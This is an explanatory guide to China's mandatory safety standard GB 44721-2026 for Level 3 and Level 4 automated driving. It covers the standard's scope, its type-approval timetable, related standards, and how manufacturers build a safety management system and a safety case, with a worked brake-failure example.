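# China's 2027 safety standard for automated driving: what carmakers, truck makers and robotaxi companies must do

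## What the standard is and how China approves vehicles

GB 44721-2026, "Intelligent and connected vehicle – Safety requirements for automated driving system", is China's first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving. It covers cars, buses, vans and trucks (categories M and N), but not automated parking systems. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which controls vehicle approval in China, developed the standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China approved it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. MIIT explained its contents in a statement of 4 August, which Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) reprints in full.

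An automated driving system here means the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and reacting to what happens on it. Most of the "smart driving" that Chinese carmakers sell today does less than that, so the standard does not apply to it.

### Levels 2, 3 and 4

China grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 in a recommended standard of 2021, GB/T 40429. The grades broadly parallel those of SAE International, the engineering society whose scale most of the world uses, according to NewlyPossible.org's guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). A Level 5 system would work under all conditions. The commercial questions arise at Levels 2 to 4.

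A Level 2 system controls steering and speed, but has only part of the ability to detect objects and events and respond to them. The National Technical Committee of Auto Standardization, which drafts China's vehicle standards, defines it this way in *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025), its notes on a separate standard for Level 2. The system may not brake for a strip of tyre in the road, for example, so the person at the wheel is still driving and must brake if it doesn't. The committee said that more than 50% of new-energy vehicles had such systems, and it traced a series of crashes to the systems' limits and to drivers who misused them. MIIT says the driver must stay actively engaged, according to China Daily's *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems* (2026). Level 2 now has a separate mandatory standard, GB 47955-2026.

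At Level 3 the same commuter sits in the driver's seat with her belt on while the system does all the driving, but she must remain able to take over. When the car reaches temporary roadworks that have wiped out the lane markings, the system issues a takeover request, the signal for her to resume driving, and she takes the wheel. If she does not, the system has to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, bringing the car to a safe stop by itself. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), an English translation of the new standard's voluntary predecessor, gives roadworks and missing lane markings as its examples of an unplanned takeover. Under that earlier standard, the system kept driving during the request, and the driver normally had at least ten seconds to respond before the manoeuvre began. A severe failure could trigger the manoeuvre without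 a request.

Suppose a robotaxi is driving at Level 4 in the Nanshan district of Shenzhen, where *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (People's Daily Online, 2026) pictures one of Pony.ai's self-driving taxis. The passenger is in the back seat, and the rain grows heavier than the system was built for. The system has to recognise that it can't continue, find somewhere safe and stop there. Its designers may not count on a driver to take over.

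Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters and chief engineer of the China Automotive Standardization Research Institute, made the same distinction in an interview with Xinhua's Tang (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*. At Level 3, the user must remain able to take over and must respond promptly when asked to do so. At Level 4, the system performs the driving task alone and does not rely on a driver in the car as the fallback. Sun said a Level 3 vehicle should end its manoeuvre by stopping at the roadside, where it does not obstruct traffic. A Level 4 vehicle should reach a safe area clear of traffic, which Sun called the higher demand.

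A Level 3 car must be able to pull over unaided. This requirement was already in the first draft, as Caixin Global's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reported in February. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026), from the Malaysian motoring site paultan.org, concluded that it brings Chinese Level 3 closer to SAE's Level 4. That may be true of the car's capability, but the division of roles between person and system has not changed. Unlike a Level 4 maker, a Level 3 maker may still design for a person who is present, belted and fit to drive, with the automatic stop as a backup in case that person fails.

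Both levels work only within operating conditions that the manufacturer designs for and declares, such as roads, speeds and weather. A system built only for dry motorways in daylight can still be Level 3, provided that it recognises dusk or a wet road and acts in time. In China, the conditions also cover the state of the car and the driver. Under the 2024 text, a Level 3 system could start only if the driver was in the seat, belted and able to drive, the data recorder was ready, and no fault or running software update affected the system.

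### Mandatory and recommended standards

The prefix GB marks a mandatory Chinese national standard, and GB/T marks a recommended one. Under the Standardization Law, nobody may produce, sell, import or provide a product that fails a mandatory standard, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. The state only encourages companies to adopt recommended standards.

A recommended standard can become binding in practice when a regulation, permit or contract depends on it. The independent tests in GB 44721-2026, for example, follow three recommended standards: GB/T 41798 for test tracks, GB/T 44719 for public roads and GB/T 47025 for simulation. A company that ignores these standards because they are marked "/T" will be badly prepared for the inspection.

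Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles were already subject to mandatory standards on cybersecurity (GB 44495-2024), software updates (GB 44496-2024) and the recording of automated-driving data (GB 44497-2024), which took effect on 1 January 2026. But China had no binding rule on how safely an automated driving system must drive or how its maker must prove that it does.

### Approval before sale

China enforces such rules mainly through type approval, which means the government must approve a vehicle model before anyone may make and sell it. MIIT approves both the manufacturer and the model based on documents and test reports. The police will not register a Chinese-made car if its model lacks this approval.

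In the United States, by contrast, no agency approves a model in advance. The manufacturer itself certifies that its vehicles meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration checks afterwards by buying and testing cars and investigating defects, and it can compel a recall. An American maker that misjudges a requirement therefore learns of it when the cars are already on the road, whereas in China the dispute comes before the launch and delays it.

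GB 44721-2026 is enforced mainly through type approval, according to *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards for European industry. A new Level 3 or Level 4 model that fails the standard will not get type approval and cannot go on sale, the trade news service Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in June. Models that already hold approval have longer to comply. The assessment covers much more than the finished car's behaviour on a track. *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving* (Internet Info Agency, 2026), which describes the June draft, lists the system's software, sensing equipment, driving functions, operating conditions and strategy for the minimal risk manoeuvre.

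In 2025, MIIT conditionally approved two Level 3 models (Tang and Zhou, 2026, *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布*), before any mandatory standard for such systems existed. The new standard provides what MIIT calls a uniform baseline for admission, so a company can know in advance which requirements the ministry will apply.

### From the 2024 text to the final one

The first version, GB/T 44721-2024, was published and took effect on 29 September 2024. Industry was heavily involved in drafting it. A copy of the official record posted by 天天值得买 (2026), *GB/T 44721-2024 智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统通用技术要求*, lists Huawei, Baidu, XPeng, Geely, Great Wall, the truck maker FAW Jiefang and the Chinese arms of Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Bosch among the drafting organisations. Sun Hang is among the named drafters.

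The voluntary standard already contained much of what now becomes compulsory, so a company that took it seriously in 2024 has done some of the work. It included the takeover request and the minimal risk manoeuvre, and it required a Level 3 system to judge the driver's fitness by at least two indicators, such as eye state and head movement. An appendix called for manufacturers to set up a safety management system, meaning a permanent organisation and procedures for managing risk over the vehicle's life.

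MIIT had the committee begin work on a mandatory version in 2025 and published the first draft on 12 February 2026, with comments open until 13 April. SESEC's *MIIT Call for Comments on Five Mandatory Vehicle Standards* (2026) attributed the change to mandatory status to public concern about the safety of self-driving cars. The draft already proposed a start date of 1 July 2027. IGARR's *China* (2026), a notice of 26 March from a Brussels institute for automotive regulation, mistakenly reported that China had "published" the new standard, four months before the final version came out.

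IGARR's chapter-by-chapter comparison shows how the draft differs from the 2024 text. The title changed from "general technical requirements" to "safety requirements", and the duties of the manufacturer's safety organisation moved from the appendix to their own chapter. The 2024 text already required manufacturers to have such an organisation, but the draft added outside checks. Two new chapters set out how inspectors should verify the organisation and examine the safety case, the structured file in which a manufacturer argues from evidence that its system is safe enough. The draft also added a chapter on when two vehicles count as the same type, and separate appendices for Level 3 on expressways and for Level 4.

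MIIT released the approval draft, the version that goes to the approving bodies, on 16 June and took comments from 17 to 24 June. LexisNexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) lists 18 main changes from the 2024 text, which match IGARR's March list almost item for item. The structure had apparently settled by spring, though such lists would not show a change in a time limit or a test threshold.

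The standard was approved on 30 July, and MIIT announced it on 4 August. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported the release of the full text on 1 September. For most of August, people outside the process had only MIIT's summary and the June draft to work from. Many of the durations, distances and test counts in circulation come from that draft, so a company should check them against the final text before designing anything around them.

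### The four parts and the central rule

MIIT describes the standard in four parts. The first covers the manufacturer's organisation, which must be able to manage safety from design through production to use on the road. This includes safety policy, risk management, safety assurance and safety improvement. The manufacturer must also run simulation, track and road tests during development and have adequate resources for them. The second part covers driving performance, including when the system must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre and how it must carry it out. The third covers interaction with users. Switching the system on and off must be safe, its signals must make its state clear, and a Level 3 system must monitor whether the driver is able to take over. The manufacturer must also tell buyers what the system can and cannot do, through channels such as its website and the car's screen as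 well as the manual. The fourth part covers inspection, which consists of a check of the manufacturer's safety organisation, a check of the safety case, and a confirmatory test in which an independent body checks whether the vehicle performs as described in the safety case. MIIT says that the core requirements agree with the UN's new global regulation on automated driving, while the test scenarios suit Chinese roads. Sun gave the example of electric bicycles, which have their own test scenario.

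One rule in the second part governs the rest. According to MIIT, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver performing the driving task, and must not create unreasonable safety risks for its users or other people on the road. Some English versions say "qualified" instead of "competent" for the Chinese *hégé* (合格), which can mean either.

The standard compares a system with a sober, attentive driver. This is harder to match than the average driver in crash statistics, which include people who are drunk, drowsy or reading their phones. The clause on unreasonable risk also applies. On a natural reading, a system that drives better than a good driver overall could still fail if it had a dangerous weakness, such as not recognising an overturned lorry.

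The 2024 text also prohibited unreasonable risk and required that the system cause no collision that was reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The attentive driver is a more familiar benchmark for inspectors, but MIIT's wording contains no crash rate or other figure. A manufacturer therefore has to make the comparison itself, using its safety case and test results, and persuade an inspector that it is sound.

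## Which vehicles must comply, and by when

Whether GB 44721-2026 applies depends on each vehicle's category and the automation level of each function in it. A company therefore has to sort its product range by both before preparing for inspection.

Category M covers vehicles built to carry people, and category N covers vehicles built to carry goods. USITO's *SAMR & SAC Released Mandatory National Standard Intelligent and Connected Vehicle*, a trade-association notice, counts light-, medium- and heavy-duty trucks among the goods vehicles. The standard therefore applies to both a family saloon with a Level 3 expressway function and a heavy tractor unit that drives itself between depots.

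### Sorting function by function

One car can have several functions at different levels. If a car drives itself on expressways at Level 3, helps its driver through city streets at Level 2 and parks itself in a garage at Level 4, only the expressway function falls under GB 44721-2026.

The city function falls under GB 47955-2026, the mandatory standard for Level 2, which applies from 1 January 2027, six months before the automated driving standard. It covers single-lane, multilane and navigation-assisted systems and sets requirements for functions, data recording, safety guarantees and user training, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). In *自动驾驶L3/L4 强制国标落地* (2026), the car-industry column 芝能汽车 interpreted the near-simultaneous timing as a sign that regulators want separate rules for driver assistance and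 automated driving. A carmaker that finds the Level 3 requirements too demanding could sell similar hardware as Level 2, but it would have to meet GB 47955-2026, and its customers would still have to drive.

Automated parking, which GB 44721-2026 excludes, will probably get its own mandatory standard. MIIT published a draft on 20 October 2026, with comments due by 19 December and a proposed start date of 1 January 2028. The draft covers Level 3 and Level 4 parking in M and N vehicles and imposes the same kinds of duty as GB 44721-2026, including safety documentation and confirmatory tests, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. For now, automated parking has only a recommended standard, GB/T 47031-2026. A separate draft in the same package covers Level 2 parking assistance.

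Small driverless delivery vehicles follow local rules, which call them "functional driverless vehicles" (功能型无人车) and differ from place to place. In Shenzhen, Longgang district's July 2026 rules cover delivery, mobile retail and security patrols but not street cleaning, which the city of Yantai's rules include. In October, Jining deleted a clause that had allowed exploratory tests of such vehicles outside the usual number-plate system. A delivery company should check a vehicle's category before considering its cargo, because a low-speed delivery pod may need only local permission, while a Level 4 van that its maker submits for approval as a category N vehicle must meet the national standard.

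### The two compliance dates

The timetable that newspapers reported comes from the June approval draft, whose terms Zhang Bing of the Beijing News gave in *自动驾驶新国标公示,要求系统应达到“合格驾驶人”水平* (2026). Models that newly apply for type approval must comply from the day the standard takes effect, 1 July 2027. Models that already hold approval must comply "from the 13th month" after that day. The deadline for a new model therefore depends on when its maker applies for approval, not on when the model launches.

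The press has turned the 13th month into two different dates. Zhang described a one-year transition, which would end on 1 July 2028. Internet Info Agency wrote of a 13-month transition and put compliance at 1 August 2028, as did the self-published column 汽车显微镜 (2026) in *自动驾驶新国标将于何时强制实施，留给企业多少准备时间？*

July 2028 is the more likely start date. If July 2027 is the first month, July 2028 is the 13th, so a duty that begins in the 13th month begins on 1 July 2028. The August date would be right only if 13 full months had to pass first, and the draft's wording (自实施之日起第13个月开始执行) does not say that. July is also safer to plan for, because a company that is ready by then is ready on either reading.

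Reports on the final text, such as 金融界's *我国L3/L4自动驾驶强制国标正式文件发布，2027年7月1日实施* (2026), confirm the start date of 1 July 2027 but do not quote the transition clause. A company with an approved model should therefore check that clause in the final text before it sets a production schedule.

The draft's timetable refers to vehicle models and does not mention individual cars already on the road. Since type approval controls what a company may make and sell, this probably means that cars built from July 2028 must comply and that owners of older cars need not have them retrofitted.

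### When a change makes a new model

The extra year is only worth having if the model stays the same model under the June draft's new criteria for vehicle types.

Whether a change counts probably depends on how it affects the five elements assessed for type approval: software, sensors, driving functions, operating conditions and the minimal risk manoeuvre. Internet Info Agency listed these elements without thresholds, so how large a change has to be is unclear from its summary.

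Some changes would be risky under almost any threshold. A maker might replace a lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) with a cheaper, shorter-range one, open a daytime system to night driving, or raise the system's top speed from 80 to 120 km/h. It might also change the minimal risk manoeuvre so that the car crosses to the hard shoulder instead of stopping in its lane. After each of these changes, the vehicle does something the original tests did not examine, or does it with different equipment.

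Software is harder to judge because every update changes it. An update will probably create a new type if it alters how the system drives or undermines the evidence in the safety case. If every code change counted, a maker could not fix a fault without a fresh approval, but if none did, the approval would soon describe a system that no longer existed. This threshold is an inference about how inspectors will apply the rule, so it needs checking against the criteria in the final text.

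This matters most for over-the-air updates, which the maker sends to cars through a wireless connection. An update can alter every element on the agency's list except the physical sensors, and it can do so overnight in every car of a model. The mandatory standard on software updates, GB 44496-2024, already requires the maker to have a management system for them. The sensible place for a check on vehicle type is inside that system, before each release:

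- If the update repairs a fault and leaves the approved functions, operating conditions and minimal risk manoeuvre as they were, the maker records why and follows its normal update procedure.
- If the update changes one of them, the maker holds it back until it knows whether the change needs a new approval.

A model approved before July 2027 loses the rest of its transition period if the maker changes it enough to create a new type. For example, if adding one feature in November 2027 creates a new type, the maker must apply for approval as a new model, and the standard applies at once. The maker may do better to save larger improvements for a version that already complies.

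### The other mandatory standards

A Level 3 or Level 4 programme must also meet the mandatory standards below. The dates come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, as of 21 November 2026.

| Standard | Subject | In force | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB 44495-2024 | Cybersecurity | 1 January 2026; for new types, applications from 1 July 2026 | A cybersecurity management system, and tests of external connections, communications, updates and data |
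| GB 44496-2024 | Software updates | 1 January 2026; for new types, applications from 1 July 2026 | An update management system and tests on the vehicle, including over-the-air updates |
| GB 44497-2024 | Data recording | 1 January 2026 | A recorder for automated-driving operation and events |
| GB 7258-2026 | General vehicle safety | 1 July 2027 | The safety baseline for motor vehicles, automated or not; replaces the 2017 edition |
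| GB 1589-2026 | Dimensions, axle loads and masses | 1 July 2027 | Size and weight limits that now make allowance for radar, cameras and antennas; replaces the 2016 edition |
| GB 48320-2026 | Spatiotemporal data: sensing | 1 October 2027 | Basic security requirements for the systems that sense such data |
| GB 48319-2026 | Spatiotemporal data: processing | 1 October 2027 | Basic requirements for processing such data securely |

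The two dates for cybersecurity and software updates come from an amendment of 28 January 2026. It limited both standards to M and N vehicles and applied them to new types whose makers seek approval on or after 1 July 2026. Any Level 3 model that enters the approval process in 2027 must therefore meet both standards.

The recorder under GB 44497-2024 stores what the automated driving system was doing. Courts may order companies to hand over its data after a crash. It is separate from the ordinary event data recorder, which captures the crash itself. That recorder has its own mandatory standard, GB 39732-2020, which applies mainly to passenger cars fitted with one.

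Three of the texts, GB 44721-2026, GB 7258-2026 and GB 1589-2026, take effect on 1 July 2027. GB 1589 began its final consultation alongside the automated-driving draft on 16 June 2026, according to SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026). It matters to any company that mounts sensors on the outside of a vehicle, because a few extra centimetres can count towards a size limit. GB 7258 has a more general purpose. Its drafting group, which included the police ministry's road-safety research centre (公安部道路交通安全研究中心), complained that the 2017 edition had too few provisions for new-energy vehicles and cars with driver assistance, while accidents involving them were increasing.

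The spatiotemporal standards are the easiest to overlook because they come from the Ministry of Natural Resources and take effect in October 2027, three months after the rest. Spatiotemporal data are tied to a place and a time, and an automated vehicle gathers them continuously as it maps its surroundings. A company that finalizes its sensors and data systems for a July 2027 application without accounting for these standards may soon have to redo part of the work.

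MIIT plans further rules. Its October drafts include a vehicle data-security standard, proposed to start on 1 July 2028, and new lighting rules, proposed for 1 January 2028. The lighting draft would let makers fit blue-green lamps that show when the automated driving system is on, but only if the system is Level 3 or higher and meets GB 44721. Both drafts could still change, so makers might leave room for them in their designs without yet committing to the details.

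### Three cases with dates

If a carmaker applies for type approval of a new Level 3 saloon in August 2027, the car must meet GB 44721-2026 in full, with no transition period. It must also meet the 2026 editions of GB 7258 and GB 1589, subject to the transition clauses in those two standards.

If the carmaker applies in May 2027 and MIIT approves the car in June, the car counts as an already approved model and has until 1 July 2028 to comply. If the application is still pending on 1 July 2027, the car is not yet approved, but its application was made before the start date. The draft's timetable, as Zhang reported it, has no separate category for such a car. The wording favours the carmaker, because the duty for new models applies to new applications, but the carmaker should ask MIIT in advance.

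A carmaker that applies early would still face demanding requirements. The ministries' guide to the 2023 national pilot for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, already requires a dedicated development organisation and full-time teams for functional safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Applying in May gives the carmaker about a year of sales before it has to meet the new standard. That may be worthwhile if its safety case is far from finished, but if the safety case is nearly done, the carmaker would go through approval twice for little benefit.

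The second case is a Level 3 model that MIIT approved in 2025 and that is still in production in 2028. If it remains the same type, nothing changes on 1 July 2027, and cars that leave the factory before 1 July 2028 can still follow the old approval. From that date the model has to comply, or the maker risks building cars it cannot lawfully sell. The maker has to start work well before then, because a system designed before the standard existed may need new hardware as well as new documents. The maker could instead end production, or remove the Level 3 function and sell the car with Level 2 assistance under GB 47955-2026.

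GB 44721-2026 does not by itself take a robotaxi off the road on 1 July 2027 if the vehicle carries passengers on a city permit and has no national type approval, because both dates in the standard depend on type approval. City permits are a separate route. In Xiamen, for example, the draft rules in 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026) would let companies test vehicles, carry people or goods on a trial basis and run trial commercial services, and the traffic police would issue temporary plates for test vehicles. A city can still write the standard into its own permit conditions.

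Different rules apply when the operator wants to leave the trial stage. *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, Han Kun, 2023) explains that the national pilot requires product approval before road use. Shanghai's rules of October 2026 likewise set vehicle-approval and registration conditions for commercial services. If the robotaxi's maker applies for national approval in September 2027, the vehicle counts as a new model, even if it has already been on the city's streets for years. It gets no transition period and must meet the whole standard from the start.

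## Building the safety organisation and the safety case

A manufacturer needs a safety management system and a safety case before an independent body tests its Level 3 or Level 4 vehicle. The management system covers how the company works, while the safety case covers one driving system in one type of vehicle. A carmaker with three Level 3 models would therefore probably run a single management system and write three safety cases that share much of their text.

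The safety organisation and the safety case matter more than paperwork does under most vehicle standards, because this standard seems to contain few numbers. A conventional brake standard sets a stopping distance, and the car either meets it or doesn't. The spring 2026 draft instead used undefined words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", according to *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, an analysis by the US law firm Sidley based on an AI translation. The UN regulation that the standard's core requirements follow takes much the same approach. In March a Japanese co-chair of the UN drafting group said the UN texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

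### The safety management system

MIIT's four headings for the safety management system are safety policy, risk management, safety assurance and safety improvement. To make these concrete, suppose that several cars of one model brake hard on an expressway because the automated driving system mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle, but nobody is hurt.

If cars brake needlessly for a bridge's shadow, the company first has to notice through safety assurance, which means checking whether safety measures work in practice. This requires road data good enough to distinguish needless braking from necessary braking. In risk management, engineers then estimate how often the shadow appears, how likely the car behind is to hit the braking car, and what would reduce the risk. The safety policy should already give someone the authority to act on their findings and switch the function off on that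 road, even during a big sales campaign. After the repair, safety improvement should prevent the fault from recurring, for instance by adding bridge shadows to the tests for every later model.

Aviation has long used nearly the same four headings, but its last one is "safety promotion", which mostly means training and communication. The Chinese term, 安全提升, could cover those too. Companies should plan for training as well as better procedures until they have checked the clause in the final text.

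*China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that the system must cover design, production, over-the-air updates, the response to accidents after sale and supply chain risks. Regulators may review the system periodically, so a company has to keep its team in place after approval.

The 2023 pilot guide is probably the best indication of what this means day to day, although it predates the standard and binds only companies in the national pilot. It requires them to manage both functional safety, which covers faults such as a broken brake valve, and "safety of the intended functionality", which covers cases like the bridge shadow, where nothing is broken but the design isn't good enough. They must also have an emergency plan and a procedure for tracing the causes of accidents, and must assess how each software update affects safety. They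 must keep their update records until at least ten years after they stop making the product.

### What goes into the safety case

Xiao and Ge report that a 17-page appendix to the final standard sets out how to compile the safety case. This appendix was already the longest part of the spring draft. The left-hand column below follows Sidley's list of the main contents in that draft, and the right-hand column gives invented examples.

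| Part of the file | What it might contain for a Level 3 expressway car |
|---|---|
| Description of functions | The car keeps its lane, changes lanes and controls its speed up to 100 km/h on dry or wet expressways, but does not drive itself in snow |
| Architecture | A plan of the sensors, computers, power supplies, brakes and steering, showing which of them have a backup |
| Safety concept | The strategy for staying safe when something fails, including when the system issues a takeover request and where it stops |
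| Hazards | Everything that could cause harm, from a failed brake circuit to a lorry lying across the road, with a rating for each |
| Verification and validation | Tests of whether the system meets its specification, and of whether the specification is good enough for real traffic |
| Claims, arguments and evidence | The reasoning that leads from all this material to the conclusion that the car is safe enough |

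The draft sorted hazard scenarios by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a scale from the international functional-safety standard ISO 26262. Engineers score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), for exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (1 to 4), and for controllability, meaning how hard it would be for the people involved to prevent the harm (1 to 3). They then add the three scores. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

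Loss of braking on an expressway scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. Automation can raise the last score. A driver who is watching the road may avoid a crash when the brakes are weak by steering away or pumping the pedal, but a Level 3 user who has stopped watching probably can't react in time.

The June draft required manufacturers to argue for safety through claims, arguments and evidence, according to Internet Info Agency. A claim must be specific enough that it could be proved false. "The brakes are robust" is too vague, but "If the main circuit fails at any speed up to 100 km/h, the car stops without hitting the vehicle ahead" is specific enough. The evidence consists of test results, calculations and records. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. It is easy to leave out because the connection looks obvious to the engineers who ran the tests.

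Wagner and Carlan, writing for Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, distinguish between the validity and soundness of such arguments. An argument is valid if its premises would give enough confidence in the conclusion were they true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, accurate brake tests on a dry track do not make a valid argument about wet roads. A valid argument about dry roads is still unsound if somebody measured the braking distance wrongly.

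### One claim from end to end

For example, the safety case for a Level 3 car that drives itself on expressways at up to 100 km/h might claim that the car stops safely if its main braking circuit fails. The car and its figures are invented.

Under the pilot guide, engineers define the system, identify hazardous events, rate them, set a safety goal for each, and turn the goals into requirements for particular parts. In this case, the hazard is that the car brakes too weakly when the system requests braking and nobody has a foot on the pedal. It is rated ASIL D, and the safety goal might be that the car can always brake hard enough to avoid the vehicle ahead.

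The maker's design measure is a second, smaller brake unit with its own controller and power supply. A monitor detects the loss of pressure and switches to the backup within 0.3 seconds. The backup slows the car at 5 metres per second squared (m/s²), compared with 8 m/s² for the main brakes. The system then begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, steers to the hard shoulder and holds the car there with the parking brake.

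The argument has to show that braking at 5 m/s² is enough. At 100 km/h the car covers 27.8 metres a second, so it travels 8.3 metres in the 0.3 seconds before the backup takes hold. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which adds 77.2 metres, for a total of 85.5. The fault could show up just as the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², because a hidden fault may only come to light when the system brakes hard. The car ahead needs 48.2 metres to stop, and the system keeps a two-second gap of 55.6 metres. The car therefore has 103.8 metres available and stops with 18.3 metres to spare.

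Three kinds of test can support this argument:

- In simulation, engineers can repeat the failure thousands of times at different speeds, gaps and gradients.
- On a track, they can disable the main circuit in a moving car and measure the switch-over time and the deceleration. The pilot guide names this method, fault injection, among its functional-safety tests.
- On public roads they can't cut the brakes, but they can find out whether the car really keeps its two-second gap in dense traffic, how often the monitor raises false alarms, and how much of the route has a hard shoulder.

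Internet Info Agency reported that the June draft required simulation, track and road results to jointly support the safety claims, in both the range of scenarios and the depth of testing. Road tests therefore still matter to a claim about brake failure, even though they don't include brake failures.

Some risk remains because another car may cut in and halve the gap just before the failure, the driver behind may not react to the slowing car, or the failure may happen in a tunnel with no shoulder. The file should describe these cases, estimate how often they occur, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable or what else the maker has done about it.

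An inspector might next ask how heavy the test car was. Suppose the engineers ran every track test on level ground with only a driver aboard, at 1,900 kg. Extra weight barely changes how quickly the main brakes slow the car, because tyre grip is what limits them. But the backup is limited by the force its smaller unit can produce, and if passengers and luggage bring the car to 2,400 kg, the same force slows it at only 4.0 m/s². A 4% descent reduces that by another 0.4 m/s².

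| | Driver only, level road | Full load, 4% descent |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration on the backup brakes | 5.0 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² |
| Distance the car needs | 85.5 m | 116.5 m |
| Distance available | 103.8 m | 106.3 m |
| Result | 18.3 m to spare | 10.2 m too short |

The loaded car hits the one in front. Every measurement in the file was correct, but the track tests covered only one combination of load and slope, and the claim covered all those in which the system may drive. The maker could fit a stronger backup or lower the speed on descents. It could also lengthen the gap to two and a half seconds, which would leave 3.6 metres to spare.

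The inspector may also look for anything the two circuits share. If both draw power from the same battery or fluid from the same reservoir, one failure can disable both, and then none of these distances applies.

### When the driving system comes from a supplier

Many Chinese carmakers buy their driving systems from companies such as Huawei or the software developer Momenta, but the standard's duties still fall on the vehicle manufacturer, which must run the safety management system and submit the safety documents. According to the Economic Observer (2026), Tsinghua University professor Li Jun put the change strongly, saying that responsibility moves from the driver to the carmaker, which must prove safety throughout, monitor its cars on the road and answer for them for life.

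*Safety assurance argument context for automated driving*, a 2024 white paper from MISRA, a body best known for its rules on vehicle software, found that no single organisation was responsible for assuring that all aspects of automated driving work together to avoid harm to people. China's standard gives the carmaker that responsibility, at least for the vehicle itself.

The carmaker can't do it without the supplier, which holds much of the evidence. The pilot guide requires agreements with suppliers that define each side's role, both for faults and for weaknesses in the design. A workable division might look like this:

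| Work | Supplier | Carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Hands over the design description, test results and known weaknesses of each version | Checks that they cover the conditions in which its own car will drive |
| Vehicle | Specifies what the software needs from the brakes, steering, sensors and power supply | Proves that the car provides it, even after a fault |
| Hazards | Analyses the hazards of the driving system | Adds those that arise from the combination with its car, and answers for the whole list |
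| Updates | Explains each change and repeats the tests it affects | Decides whether to release the update and whether it needs a new approval |
| Accidents | Analyses what the software did | Collects the data, reports to the authorities and decides whether to switch the function off |

Problems tend to arise where the supplier's work depends on the carmaker's. A supplier that sells one system to several carmakers has to develop it on assumptions about the car, for example that the backup brakes always provide 5 m/s² of deceleration. The carmaker's brake engineers may have measured 5 m/s² in an empty car and reported it accurately. A loaded car brakes less strongly, so it could crash even though both teams did their own work correctly. Similarly, a camera on the roof of a tall SUV may have a view over most traffic, but on a low saloon its view may be mostly blocked by the vehicle in front.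 The carmaker therefore needs the supplier's assumptions in writing and has to test each one in its own vehicle.

A supplier may also refuse to give a carmaker its source code or training data, especially if the carmaker is developing a rival system. The contract could instead let the carmaker's engineers and the inspectors examine sensitive material at the supplier's offices. It should also oblige the supplier to report every software change and to help investigate accidents for as long as the cars are on the road. The carmaker has to negotiate these terms before it chooses the supplier, because it has little bargaining power once its car depends on the system.

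If another company operates the vehicles, it can also take on part of the work. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering consultancy, proposed that for low-speed automated vehicles in Britain, the manufacturer submit a safety case for the system and the operator submit one for its deployment. MIIT's summary of the Chinese standard describes only the manufacturer's duties.

### What a small manufacturer can buy, and what it costs

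A small manufacturer can buy the driving system, simulation software, track time, test engineers and a data platform for monitoring its cars. It can also pay consultants to help write the file. The University of York's *SACE*, a publicly available guide to safety assurance for autonomous systems, offers argument patterns that a company can adapt to its own product. One pattern might require a measure for every hazard and a test for every measure, but the company still has to find the hazards and run the tests.

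A company cannot outsource its safety decisions. The full-time safety teams that the pilot guide requires have to understand the supplier's evidence well enough to reject it if it is inadequate. If a consultant wrote the file, an employee should still be able to explain it at an inspection, including, for example, why a two-second gap is enough on a descent.

The guide lets a corporate group set up one development organisation for all its companies, so a small brand inside a large group may cope more easily than an independent maker that sells as many cars.

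Companies have ten months between the release of the full text on 1 September 2026 and the start date. Neither MIIT's announcement nor SESEC's notices on the standard give figures for costs, staffing or preparation time. In June SESEC warned that China's local requirements and tight timetable might raise compliance costs, and in August it expected entry to cost more for companies that had not prepared. The pilot guide does not specify the size of its full-time teams.

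A company can make its own estimate by working through one difficult claim, such as the brake failure, from hazard to road test, then multiplying the hours and track days this took by the number of hazards of similar weight. The estimate will be rough because later claims can reuse some of the work, but it will reflect the company's own car and existing evidence.

### How safety cases go wrong

Relying on outdated test results is probably the easiest mistake to make. A developer may release a dozen versions of its software over a year of testing, and its file may then combine track results from version 3 with road results from version 7 in an application for version 9. The pilot guide forbids changes to the automated driving software or hardware during tests, and it requires track and road records to show the versions. A developer that finds a fault halfway through still has to change the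 software, and it should then work out which results the change affects and repeat those tests.

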